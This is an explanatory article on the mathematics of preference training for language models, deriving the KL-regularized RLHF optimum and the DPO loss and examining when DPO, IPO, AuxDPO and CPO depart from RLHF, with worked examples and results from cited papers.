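# Where preference optimization algorithms depart from their derivations

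## What does the mathematics of preference training promise?

Preference training uses comparisons between responses to change how a language model answers. It follows pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, and usually a stage in which the model learns to imitate example answers. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward the kind of response that was picked.

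Developers train language models on preferences in two main ways. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first trains a reward model, a network that gives each response a score, and then trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. For each method, about a page of algebra identifies the model that training should produce. The algebra establishes less than people tend to assume, which helps explain why real models often differ from the one it identifies.

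### Responses, comparisons and rewards

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x, written π(y|x), is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Researchers call this distribution over responses the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. For any prompt, the probabilities of all possible responses sum to one, so raising the probability of one response means lowering the probability of others. Most of these probabilities are tiny. Even a response of a hundred tokens with probability 0.9 each has a probability of only about 0.00003, so researchers usually work with logarithms.

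Supervised fine-tuning, the imitation round, raises the log-probability of answers that experts wrote. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* that this amounts to minimizing the KL divergence between the experts' distribution and the model's. KL divergence is the average log ratio between two distributions, and it equals zero only when they are identical. The fine-tuned model then usually serves as the reference policy, π_ref, a fixed starting point that later training should stay close to.

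*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, set the pattern for the comparison stage. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked four to nine responses per prompt. Each ranking gives a preference pair for every two responses in it, so a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. The labelers whose judgments were used for training agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so a model of such labels has to allow for disagreement.

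The Bradley–Terry model does this with one number per response. It assumes that each response has a reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a labeler preferring y_w to y_l depends on the difference:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

A reward lead of 1 gives a response a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. Zeng and colleagues derive the logistic formula from a simple model of choice in which the labeler perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. The formula follows if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve.

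To fit a reward model, developers choose the rewards that make the observed choices most likely. In other words, they minimize

L_reward = − average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

over the preference pairs. Only differences enter. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no predicted preference, so comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of a reward. OpenAI simply shifted its scores until the human demonstrations averaged zero. The same freedom later makes DPO possible.

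### The objective and its optimum

With a reward in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximizes

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy itself generates. The coefficient β sets the price of moving away from the reference. Without this KL penalty the best policy would put all its probability on whichever response scores highest. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons to avoid that: the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and a model that always gives one answer has lost its diversity. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of the theory, adds a mathematical reason, that the penalty makes the problem well-posed.

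The best policy has an exact formula. The KL divergence is itself an average, over the policy's own responses, of log(π/π_ref). So the two terms merge into one:

average of r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))

Since r equals β · log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

β · average of log( π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / π(y|x) )

This is almost a KL divergence with its sign flipped. The obstacle is that the numerator does not sum to one over all responses, so it is not yet a probability distribution. Dividing by its sum fixes that. Call the sum Z(x), the normalizer, and define

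π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

For each prompt, the objective now reads

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt is the unique optimum. Its probability for each response is the reference probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

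Human preferences play no part in this result. It holds for any reward function, including a bad one.

To see what the formula implies, suppose a prompt has only three possible responses and β is 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 |

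The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, and dividing it by Z gives the last column. Response A is better than B, and labelers would prefer it 73% of the time. Yet A's probability drops from 0.5 to 0.433, even though this is the exact optimum, with perfect rewards and no training error. A loses probability because C is better still and the probabilities must sum to 1.

A response gains probability exactly when its reward exceeds β log Z(x), which is 1.143 here. A's reward is only 1, so A loses probability. The threshold depends on β and on every response the reference policy might give. At β = 5 the threshold falls to 0.949, and A's probability rises slightly, to 0.505.

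That heavier penalty also leaves C, the best response, at 0.247, slightly below B, the worst. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, write the relation as an identity: the log odds between two responses at the optimum equal their log odds under the reference policy plus the reward difference divided by β. If the reference policy favors the worse response strongly enough, the optimum does too. The formula therefore guarantees that the odds between two responses shift toward the preferred one, but not that the preferred response becomes more likely than it was under the reference policy or ends up more likely than its rival.

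### Reaching the optimum by sampling: PPO and GRPO

The formula for π_opt is impractical to compute directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, there are more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) gives this as the reason practitioners use approximations, usually PPO or DPO.

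Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced proximal policy optimization (PPO) in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The policy generates a batch of responses and the reward model scores them. The algorithm then estimates each token's advantage, which is how much better the result was than a second network, the value function, had predicted. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers the rest. Several updates on one batch can change the policy too much, so PPO uses clipping. It computes the ratio of each token's new probability to its probability when the batch was drawn, and removes the incentive to push that ratio outside a band such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven robotics tasks, where 0 stands for a random policy and 1 for the best result, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with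 clipping and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty. For language models, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes, the reward model's score arrives only at the last token, while the KL penalty applies at every token. Clipping keeps the policy close to the version that generated the latest batch, while the KL penalty, the only one of the two in the objective above, keeps it close to the fixed reference policy.

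PPO's value function is typically another network about as large as the policy, so it takes a lot of memory. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), removes the value function. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt. Each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives that advantage. If one response out of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, the advantages are about 1.73 and −0.58. The reward can come from a reward model or from a verifiable reward, such as a check of the final answer. The rest resembles PPO, including the clipping, except that DeepSeek moved the KL penalty from the reward to a separate term in the loss, which affects what the code actually optimizes. DeepSeek drew 64 responses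 per question with β at 0.04, and its 7-billion-parameter model went from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the groups are large because a GRPO advantage is meaningful only in comparison with the other responses to the same prompt.

### From the optimum to the DPO loss

Rafailov and colleagues ran the formula for the optimum backwards. Take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

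r(x, y) = β log(π_opt(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the implicit reward, which anyone can compute from two language models. The second term contains the intractable sum, but it takes the same value for every response to a given prompt. And the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Subtract one from the other and β log Z(x) cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log(π_opt(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_opt(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x))

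This holds in the three-response example, where A's implicit reward is log(0.433/0.5), or −0.143, and B's is log(0.096/0.3), or −1.143. Both are 1.143 below the true rewards, so their difference matches the true difference of 1.

All that remains is to put the policy in training, π_θ, where π_opt stood, and to insert the difference into the reward-model loss:

L_DPO = − average of log σ( β log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) )

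This is an ordinary classification loss. Training needs a file of preference pairs and the probabilities that two models assign to the responses, with no sampling and no separate reward model. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so every implicit reward is zero and each pair contributes log 2, about 0.69, to the loss. The gradient for each pair pushes the probability of the preferred response up and that of the dispreferred one down, more strongly when the implicit rewards rank the pair in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

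"Direct Preference Optimization" also proves that the change of variables loses no generality. As long as the reference policy gives every response some probability, any reward function can be written as β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π, up to a constant per prompt that comparisons cannot detect.

DPO caught on more slowly than its simple loss might suggest. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert recalls that the paper came out in May 2023 and that people needed until about the fall to find data and settings that worked. Lambert also warns of likelihood displacement, in which the loss falls while the preferred response becomes less likely. This can happen because the loss depends only on the margin between the two log ratios. In the example, A and B both lose probability at the optimum, even though the margin between them is exactly right.

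### What the derivation assumes

The formula for π_opt requires little more than a positive β and the freedom to choose any distribution. The claim that minimizing the DPO loss yields the policy RLHF is meant to find requires five more conditions.

- **Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.** Groups of people can violate it even when each person is consistent. Zeng and colleagues give a case with three labelers, one ranking the responses 3, 1, 2, another 2, 3, 1, and the last 1, 2, 3. Two out of three then prefer 1 to 2, two out of three prefer 2 to 3, and two out of three prefer 3 to 1. No set of rewards can reproduce that circle.
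- **The policy class contains the optimum.** Rafailov and colleagues derive it for a "general non-parametric policy class", in which the probabilities for each prompt can be set independently. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so a change to one answer disturbs others.
- **The data cover the responses.** Suppose the labelers in the example compare only A and B. The DPO loss then fixes the ratio of A to B at about 4.5 and leaves C free. A policy that gives C a probability of 0.01 and one that gives it 0.9 achieve the same loss.
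- **There is enough data.** If three labelers in four prefer one response, the loss for that pair is lowest at a margin of about 1.1. If a single labeler has seen the pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, without limit. Many preference datasets have one label per pair, so only the network's tendency to generalize across pairs, or an early stop, keeps the margins finite.
- **The optimizer reaches the minimum.** The loss of a large network has no simple bowl shape, and training runs end when the budget or the schedule does.

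None of these assumptions holds exactly, so it matters how much error each violation causes. Yang and colleagues prove an equivalence theorem for their own modified method. They assume that Bradley–Terry holds exactly, but give separate error terms to the network's limited expressiveness, the finite sample and the imperfect optimization. That seems the more useful way to state such a result, because someone could try to measure those errors. RLHF depends on much the same assumptions, but one important difference is that its policy trains on responses it has just written, and the reward model has to extrapolate to score them.

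### Three ways to miss the prediction

When a trained model departs from the formula, one of these assumptions may be false. In that case the algebra is still correct, and the remedy is to use more varied pairs, more labels, or a preference model that allows cyclic preferences.

A different failure occurs when the code optimizes something other than the stated objective. Sometimes developers do this openly. OpenAI trained its standard InstructGPT models to maximize the reward minus the KL penalty plus a third term, the likelihood of ordinary pre-training text, which it added to undo drops in performance on public benchmarks. The formula for π_opt does not describe the best policy for that sum. The problem is harder when the paper and program appear to agree, as when a program's sample-based estimate of the KL penalty has the right value but the wrong gradient. Better data won't help with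 this, and somebody has to work out what the program is optimizing.

It is also a mistake to read a theorem about the optimum as a prediction about training, even when every assumption is true and the code is correct. The derivation identifies where the loss is lowest, but not how training gets there or where the policy stands if training stops halfway. Rafailov and colleagues describe the gradient as raising the likelihood of preferred responses and lowering that of dispreferred ones, which is a fair account of its two terms for a single pair. But both terms act on the same parameters, so an actual step can make both responses less likely. The theorem doesn't guarantee that preferred responses grow steadily more likely, and response A shows that this can fail even at the optimum. Explaining how training proceeds takes a theory of how the updates behave, which is separate and harder mathematics.

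Experiments can distinguish these failures by ruling some of them out, and the original DPO paper contains one such experiment. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large, a small early language model, to write positive movie reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, they plotted the reward each policy achieved against its KL divergence from the reference. DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO was trained on the classifier's own scores. By construction, π_opt has the highest reward possible at its divergence from the reference, so PPO had not reached the optimum. Faulty preference labels or a faulty reward model cannot explain this, since that version of PPO used neither. The remaining explanations are the PPO implementation and the optimization itself, and the researchers had already tuned one of their two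 PPO versions to improve it. A single task on a small model is too little evidence to determine which method does better on chat.

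## When do DPO and reward-based training have the same solution?

DPO and RLHF have the same solution when the policy can represent any distribution over responses and the preference data determine a finite difference in reward between any two responses. The DPO loss is then the reward-model loss with the reward expressed in terms of the policy. If both methods reach their optimum, they produce the same policy, the one that is optimal for the rewards that best fit the comparisons.

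Under these conditions, DPO and reward-based training have the same solution even if preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, although people usually state the theorem with that assumption. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) proves that the optima coincide under Bradley–Terry and adds that the correspondence holds more generally. Bradley–Terry still matters because without it, the rewards that both methods rely on cannot reproduce what people prefer. When an assumption fails, it is therefore useful to check whether both methods reach the same wrong solution or different ones.

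### Preferences that no rewards can reproduce

The three labelers in the last section, whose majority votes ran in a circle, are an extreme case of a common problem. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, measure how far preferences are from fitting any set of rewards. Write f(1,2) for the log odds that people prefer response 1 to response 2. If every response has a reward, f(1,2) is just r(1) − r(2), and the rewards cancel around any triangle of responses:

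f(1,2) + f(2,3) + f(3,1) = 0

Real preferences can leave a remainder, called the curl. Triangle-curl is the average squared curl over random triples of responses. Wills and colleagues prove that triangle-curl is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the labelers' circle, each of the three log odds is log 2, so the remainder is 2.08. But preferences can fail the test without forming a circle. Suppose people prefer response 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 1 to 3, each 73% of the time. The ordering is clear, but the first two preferences imply a reward gap of 2 between responses 1 and 3, which would mean people prefer 1 to 3 88% of the time. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting rewards get the order right but miss all three probabilities, predicting 66% for the two neighboring pairs and 80% for the outer one.

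Wills and colleagues compare the loss of the best available rewards with the loss of a predictor that can treat every pair separately. The excess is at most triangle-curl divided by 24, plus a term that shrinks as the network grows. If all the probabilities stay at least δ away from 0 and 1, the excess is also at least triangle-curl times δ²/6, so a larger network cannot remove it when triangle-curl is positive. In the labelers' circle, the excess is close to the upper bound. With the three responses equally likely, triangle-curl is 0.96 (most random triples repeat a response and contribute nothing), and the bounds are 0.018 and 0.040. The best rewards treat every pair as a toss-up, which gives an excess of 0.038.

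RLHF's reward model has the same floor, so both methods go wrong here. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, because Wills and colleagues leave estimating triangle-curl from real data to future work.

### Unanimous labels

Their analysis excludes pairs on which everyone agrees, because a preference probability of 1 has infinite log odds. A Bradley–Terry model can match that probability only with an infinite reward gap, and the formula for the optimal policy then gives the losing response a probability of zero. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that this happens at any β, so a stronger KL penalty does not prevent it.

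The labels for a pair can be unanimous even when people's preferences are mixed. If people prefer one response 80% of the time, three labelers will all pick it about half the time, and a dataset with only one label per pair is always unanimous.

In theory, RLHF has the same defect. In practice, developers regularize the reward model, so the reward gaps it learns stay finite and the KL penalty still has some effect. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that this underfitting is crucial to RLHF's robustness, and that DPO loses the protection by skipping the reward model. They do not measure this effect, and they grant that stopping DPO early can limit the damage. On their account, DPO and RLHF reach different solutions partly because RLHF's reward model does not fully fit the preference data.

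Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), changes what the policy maximizes. Under Bradley–Terry, RLHF and DPO both in effect maximize the average log odds of beating a response from the data, minus the KL penalty. Log odds have no ceiling. Going from a 99% chance of winning to 99.9% adds 2.3, more than five times what going from 50% to 60% adds. IPO maximizes the plain probability of winning, which cannot exceed 1. A derivation much like DPO's turns this into a loss on preference pairs:

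L_IPO = average of ( log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2β) )²

The term 1/(2β) is a target for the margin between the two log ratios. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, so the policy should multiply the odds of the preferred response by about 148, and the loss rises if the margin exceeds the target. If the labelers split three to one, the loss for that pair is lowest at half the target. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) notes that DPO's loss on a finite dataset does not limit the margin in this way.

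However, IPO's optimum generally differs from RLHF's under Bradley–Terry rewards, because it is the policy RLHF would find if the reward were the probability of winning. According to *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023), the IPO loss keeps the ratio of two responses' probabilities near its reference value but doesn't keep either probability near its own reference value. Both probabilities could fall by a factor of a thousand without changing the loss.

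### Responses that nobody compared

If both responses in a pair lose probability, some other response has to gain it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three responses and one comparison, in which y1 beat y2.

| | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| One policy that minimizes the DPO loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
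| RLHF optimum | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The DPO loss here is log(1 + (π(y2)/π(y1))^β), which reaches its minimum of zero whenever π(y2) = 0 and π(y1) > 0, regardless of π(y3). But under the RLHF objective, any nonzero π(y3) makes the KL penalty infinite, because the reference policy assigns y3 zero probability.

Xu and colleagues use this to prove that the policies RLHF can reach are a proper subset of the policies that minimize the DPO loss. By the change of variables, any policy that is optimal for a best-fitting reward model also minimizes the DPO loss. The proof that DPO has minimizers RLHF cannot reach relies on the example, specifically on the zero in its first row.

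A language model gives every response some probability, however small. If the reference model gives y3 a probability of 0.001 instead of zero, the policy with 0.9 on y3 becomes the exact RLHF optimum for a reward function that fits the one comparison perfectly and scores y3 highly. At β = 0.1, y3 needs a reward only 0.84 higher than y1's. So for real language models the theorem's two sets of policies coincide, and the methods differ in how they fill in the missing reward. In RLHF, the reward model extrapolates to y3, and the KL penalty applies whenever the policy generates it. In DPO, y3 never enters the loss, and its probability changes only as a side effect of updates to other responses. RLHF seems safer, but it is only as safe as the reward model's extrapolation is accurate, especially when β is small. In a toy problem, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of one uncompared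 response from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO kept such responses rare.

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) shows that even with infinitely many labels for the same pairs, a policy can minimize the DPO loss while matching the optimal policy only in the relative probabilities of the responses in the data. The probabilities it gives other responses can be arbitrary.

According to *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), DPO and IPO need global coverage, meaning that no policy can give any response more than C times the probability it has under the distribution that produced the data. Reinforcement learning on fresh samples needs this bound only for policies within some KL distance of the reference. Some hundred-token responses must have a probability below 10^−510, so global coverage requires C to exceed 10^510. A language model can formally satisfy this condition, but a guarantee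 with a constant that large is useless.

Each prompt's comparisons must also form a connected graph. If they only compare A with B and C with D, they don't determine the ratio of A's probability to C's. Yang and colleagues therefore require connectedness before they extend their equivalence theorem from pairs to whole policies.

### Policies that cannot express the optimum

Even with full data coverage, unlimited labels and preferences that follow Bradley–Terry exactly, DPO can miss RLHF's solution if the network cannot represent the optimal policy. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that, among the implicit rewards the network can express, DPO finds the one that minimizes the KL divergence between predicted and true preferences, summed over pairs and weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. If the network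 can express the true rewards, the minimum is zero and the weights don't matter. Otherwise DPO fits some pairs at the expense of others, and which pairs it fits better depends on how often each occurs.

The example has three responses with true rewards 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to exp(θ), exp(−θ) and 1. At the reference, θ is 0 and each response has probability one third. This policy can favor response 1 only by suppressing response 2, which is the best. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO raises θ to make response 1 more likely than response 3, which also makes response 2 less likely. The calculation below uses β = 1.

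| Method and data | Response 1 (reward 1) | Response 2 (reward 2) | Response 3 (reward 0) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 vs 3 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 1 vs 2 | 0.186 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 1.20 |
| DPO, nearly all pairs 2 vs 3 | 0.016 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 1.75 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
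| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.091 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

In the worst case, DPO does worse than the policy it started from. RLHF with accurate rewards cannot, because staying at the reference incurs no KL penalty and any move away must gain at least as much reward as it adds in penalty. DPO can also move too far. When pairs of 2 and 3 dominate, it gets more reward than RLHF by moving further from the reference than β = 1 justifies. Global coverage holds with C = 3 in all these cases, so it is not sufficient for the two methods to agree, even if it is necessary.

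A one-parameter policy is far simpler than a language model with billions of parameters, but Gopalan and colleagues argue that misspecification is still the normal case, because the possible combinations of prompt and response far outnumber the parameters. It is less clear how much misspecification matters at that scale. A large network can probably fit every margin in a typical preference dataset, and then the conflict would only appear in how it generalizes to other pairs.

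The proposed remedy, AuxDPO, adds a free number to the implicit reward of each response in the dataset. Without restrictions, these numbers could fit all the preferences by themselves, and the policy would learn nothing. A penalty therefore confines them to patterns that, to a first approximation, have no effect on RLHF's solution. In the example, the rewards 1, 2 and 0 are the sum of two patterns. The policy can express the first, which is −0.5, 0.5 and 0. The second, which is 1.5, 1.5 and 0, rewards responses 1 and 2 equally, so it gives no reason to move θ either way. The free numbers fit the second pattern, so θ fits the first and the policy favors response 2, whichever pairs are most common in the data.

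Gopalan and colleagues prove that AuxDPO approaches RLHF's solution when β is large, but we can infer little from this about small β. In their experiments, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, before training. After training on general chat preferences, it scored 39.3% with AuxDPO, 31.7% with IPO and 27.1% with DPO. These results are encouraging for the method but are weaker evidence for the theory behind it, because the experiments did not include RLHF, whose solution AuxDPO is supposed to recover. The free number that AuxDPO adds for each response might also improve scores by reducing the effect of noisy labels.

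### Does DPO assume that the optimum ranks pairs correctly?

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO also implicitly assumes that RLHF's optimal policy gives the preferred response the higher probability for every pair in the data. According to their theorem, the two methods optimize equivalent objectives if and only if this assumption holds. It often fails, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct at β = 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated it.

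But the algebra does not need this assumption. DPO's substitution of policy probabilities for rewards is correct whichever response the optimum favors. In the three-response example from the last section, the assumption fails for B and C. At β = 5, the optimum gave C a probability of 0.247 and B 0.248, even though C's reward is higher by 2 and people prefer C to B 88% of the time. With enough labels, the DPO loss is lowest when the log odds of C over B have risen by 2/5 from their reference value of −0.405, to −0.005. RLHF's optimum has the same log odds, so the two methods agree on this pair even though both rank it wrongly.

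Yang and colleagues concede in an appendix that the substitution holds regardless, and base their argument on a proof that the objectives differ. They take a pair that violates the assumption, shift RLHF's optimum slightly toward the preferred response, and show that the DPO loss falls, which would mean that RLHF's optimum does not minimize the DPO loss. But their calculation includes only the labels that favor the preferred response. In the example, 12% of labels favor B, and the shift raises the loss on those labels. At the optimum, this increase cancels the decrease from the other labels.

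This step also never uses the fact that the pair violates the assumption. It would work on a pair that satisfies the assumption too, and would therefore prove that DPO and RLHF never agree, contradicting the other half of the theorem. The proof only demonstrates again the problem of unanimous labels, which affects both kinds of pairs. The condition is necessary for the optimum to rank pairs correctly, in RLHF as much as in DPO.

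Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF can also end up favoring the dispreferred response. They argue that a developer using RLHF can diagnose this and adjust β or the reward model, while a developer using DPO can't detect it from the loss curve. Their point about the loss curve is reasonable, but a developer using DPO can also change β, and can directly check which response the model ranks higher in every training pair.

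Their remedy, constrained preference optimization (CPO), adds a bonus to the RLHF objective for ranking the dataset's pairs correctly. In the loss, the bonus becomes an extra margin that the difference in implicit rewards has to exceed. The margin is a coefficient γ times the sum of 1/π_ref for the two responses. Taken literally, this gives a margin of about 19,000 at their setting of γ = 0.25 for two hundred-token responses in which each token has probability 0.9. Every pair would then get almost the full gradient weight however well the policy already ranked it, much like the unweighted version of DPO that Rafailov and colleagues warned could degenerate.

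CPO nevertheless did well in their tests. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult chat prompts, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. They also deliberately damaged the reference policy by training it on rejected responses. With the mildest damage, CPO's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, another chat benchmark, was 27.6%, and DPO's was 17.2%. These results are a reason to consider the extra term if correct rankings are the goal, but they cannot show that DPO departs from RLHF. None of the runs used RLHF, and the formula for RLHF's optimum implies that a bad reference policy would hurt RLHF too.

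## Why do DPO-trained models so often rank response pairs wrongly?

DPO-trained models often rank pairs wrongly because the DPO loss depends on how far training shifts the odds between two responses, while the ranking depends on the final odds. If the reference policy strongly favors the dispreferred response, training can shift the odds far toward the preferred response and still leave the dispreferred one more likely.

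Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. Reward accuracy is the share in which the preferred response has the higher reward, which for DPO is the implicit reward β log(π/π_ref). Suppose the reference policy makes the dispreferred response 1,000 times as likely as the preferred one, and DPO reduces that ratio to 10. The preferred response now has the higher implicit reward, even if both responses have become less likely. The pair counts as correct for reward accuracy but wrong for ranking accuracy, because the dispreferred response is still more likely.

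A model can also have high ranking accuracy but low reward accuracy. Before DPO starts, every implicit reward is zero, so reward accuracy is no better than chance. But Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that Gemma-7B, after pre-training alone, already ranked 77% of pairs correctly on a set of synthetic instructions.

### Rankings in open models

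Chen and colleagues tested more than a dozen open models of up to 7 billion parameters on six preference datasets, using 1,000 examples from each. The models are from early 2024 or before, so the scores are dated. Most of the models trained with DPO or RLHF ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on most datasets. Preference training also seems to have changed the rankings very little. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human judgments of chatbot replies, Zephyr-7B-DPO ranked 46.5% of test pairs correctly, compared with 46.2% for Zephyr-7B-SFT, the same model before DPO.

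To find out how well such models could have done, Chen and colleagues calculated an idealized ranking accuracy. If a share α of people prefer y_w, and preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the reward difference is log(α/(1 − α)). Putting that into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π_opt(y_w|x)/π_opt(y_l|x) = π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) · (α/(1 − α))^(1/β)

The idealized ranking accuracy, for DPO and RLHF alike, is the share of pairs for which this ratio exceeds 1.

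The calculation needs several votes per pair, which few datasets publish. Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm validation set, in which four people judged each pair. The researchers did not know β for some of the models, so they tried five values from 0.01 to 10. The table gives the median result. The length-normalized columns compare the average log-probability per token instead of the total.

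| Model | Ranking accuracy | Idealized | Length-normalized accuracy | Idealized, length-normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B-DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu-2-DPO-7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma-7B-IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The gap between actual and idealized accuracy runs from 19 points, for Gemma with length normalization, to 59 points, for Llama 2 without it.

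These gaps are probably too large. When all four labelers agreed, Chen and colleagues assumed that only 0.001 of people would prefer the other response, which makes the log odds about 6.9. But four labelers can agree even when preferences are mixed. If 80% of people prefer the response, the true log odds are only 1.4, and the formula gives a shift five times larger than the optimal policy would really make.

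The results for large β are also hard to believe. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote can at most double the odds of the preferred response over the other, yet the idealized accuracy for Zephyr is still 90% without length normalization. Its reference model ranked only 41.5% of these pairs correctly, so in almost half of all pairs, the two responses' probabilities would have to be within a factor of two of each other. A single uncertain token can change a response's probability by that much. Yang and colleagues put the idealized accuracy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct at only 54.5% for β = 0.1, though on different data.

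Another mismatch is that the formula describes a policy optimized on the test pairs, whereas developers trained these models on other data, some of it undocumented. A fairer test is whether DPO corrects rankings in its own training set.

### Why training seldom reverses a ranking

Let c be the reference policy's log ratio in the wrong direction, log(π_ref(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)), and let m be the trained policy's log ratio in the right direction, log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_θ(y_l|x)). The DPO loss for the pair is

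−log σ(β(m + c))

The policy ranks the pair correctly when m is at least zero. Chen and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when the loss is no higher than −log σ(βc). If the reference policy already ranks the pair correctly, c is negative and any loss below the starting value of 0.693 preserves the ranking. If the reference policy ranks the pair wrongly, the loss has to fall from 0.693 to −log σ(βc) for the policy to reach a tie.

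The log ratios in the table are in nats, the units of the natural logarithm. An error of 10 nats means that the reference policy makes the wrong response about 22,000 times as likely as the right one. The agreement columns give the share of people who would have to prefer y_w for the optimal policy to make both responses equally likely.

| Reference policy's error | Loss at a tie, β = 0.1 | Agreement needed, β = 0.1 | Loss at a tie, β = 0.01 | Agreement needed, β = 0.01 |
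|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (already tied) | 0.693 | 50% | 0.693 | 50% |
| 10 nats | 0.313 | 73% | 0.644 | 52.5% |
| 50 nats | 0.007 | 99.3% | 0.474 | 62% |

Errors of this size are ordinary for whole responses. If each token has a probability of about 0.37, it lowers the response's log-probability by one nat, so a preferred response only ten tokens longer than the rejected one has a log-probability 10 nats lower.

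The agreement columns suggest a more favorable reading of DPO, in which the optimal policy itself ranks some pairs wrongly. If three in four people prefer y_w, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 shifts the log-odds toward y_w by 11 nats. This reverses a 10-nat error in the reference model but only reduces a 50-nat error to 39. Better optimization would not fix the remaining error, because it follows from the KL penalty. Lowering β changes the optimal policy, but reversing the error still requires a shift of the full 50 nats.

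IPO has a similar limit. Its target margin at β = 0.1 is 5 nats, so any pair that the reference policy misranks by more than that stays misranked even if the loss is zero.

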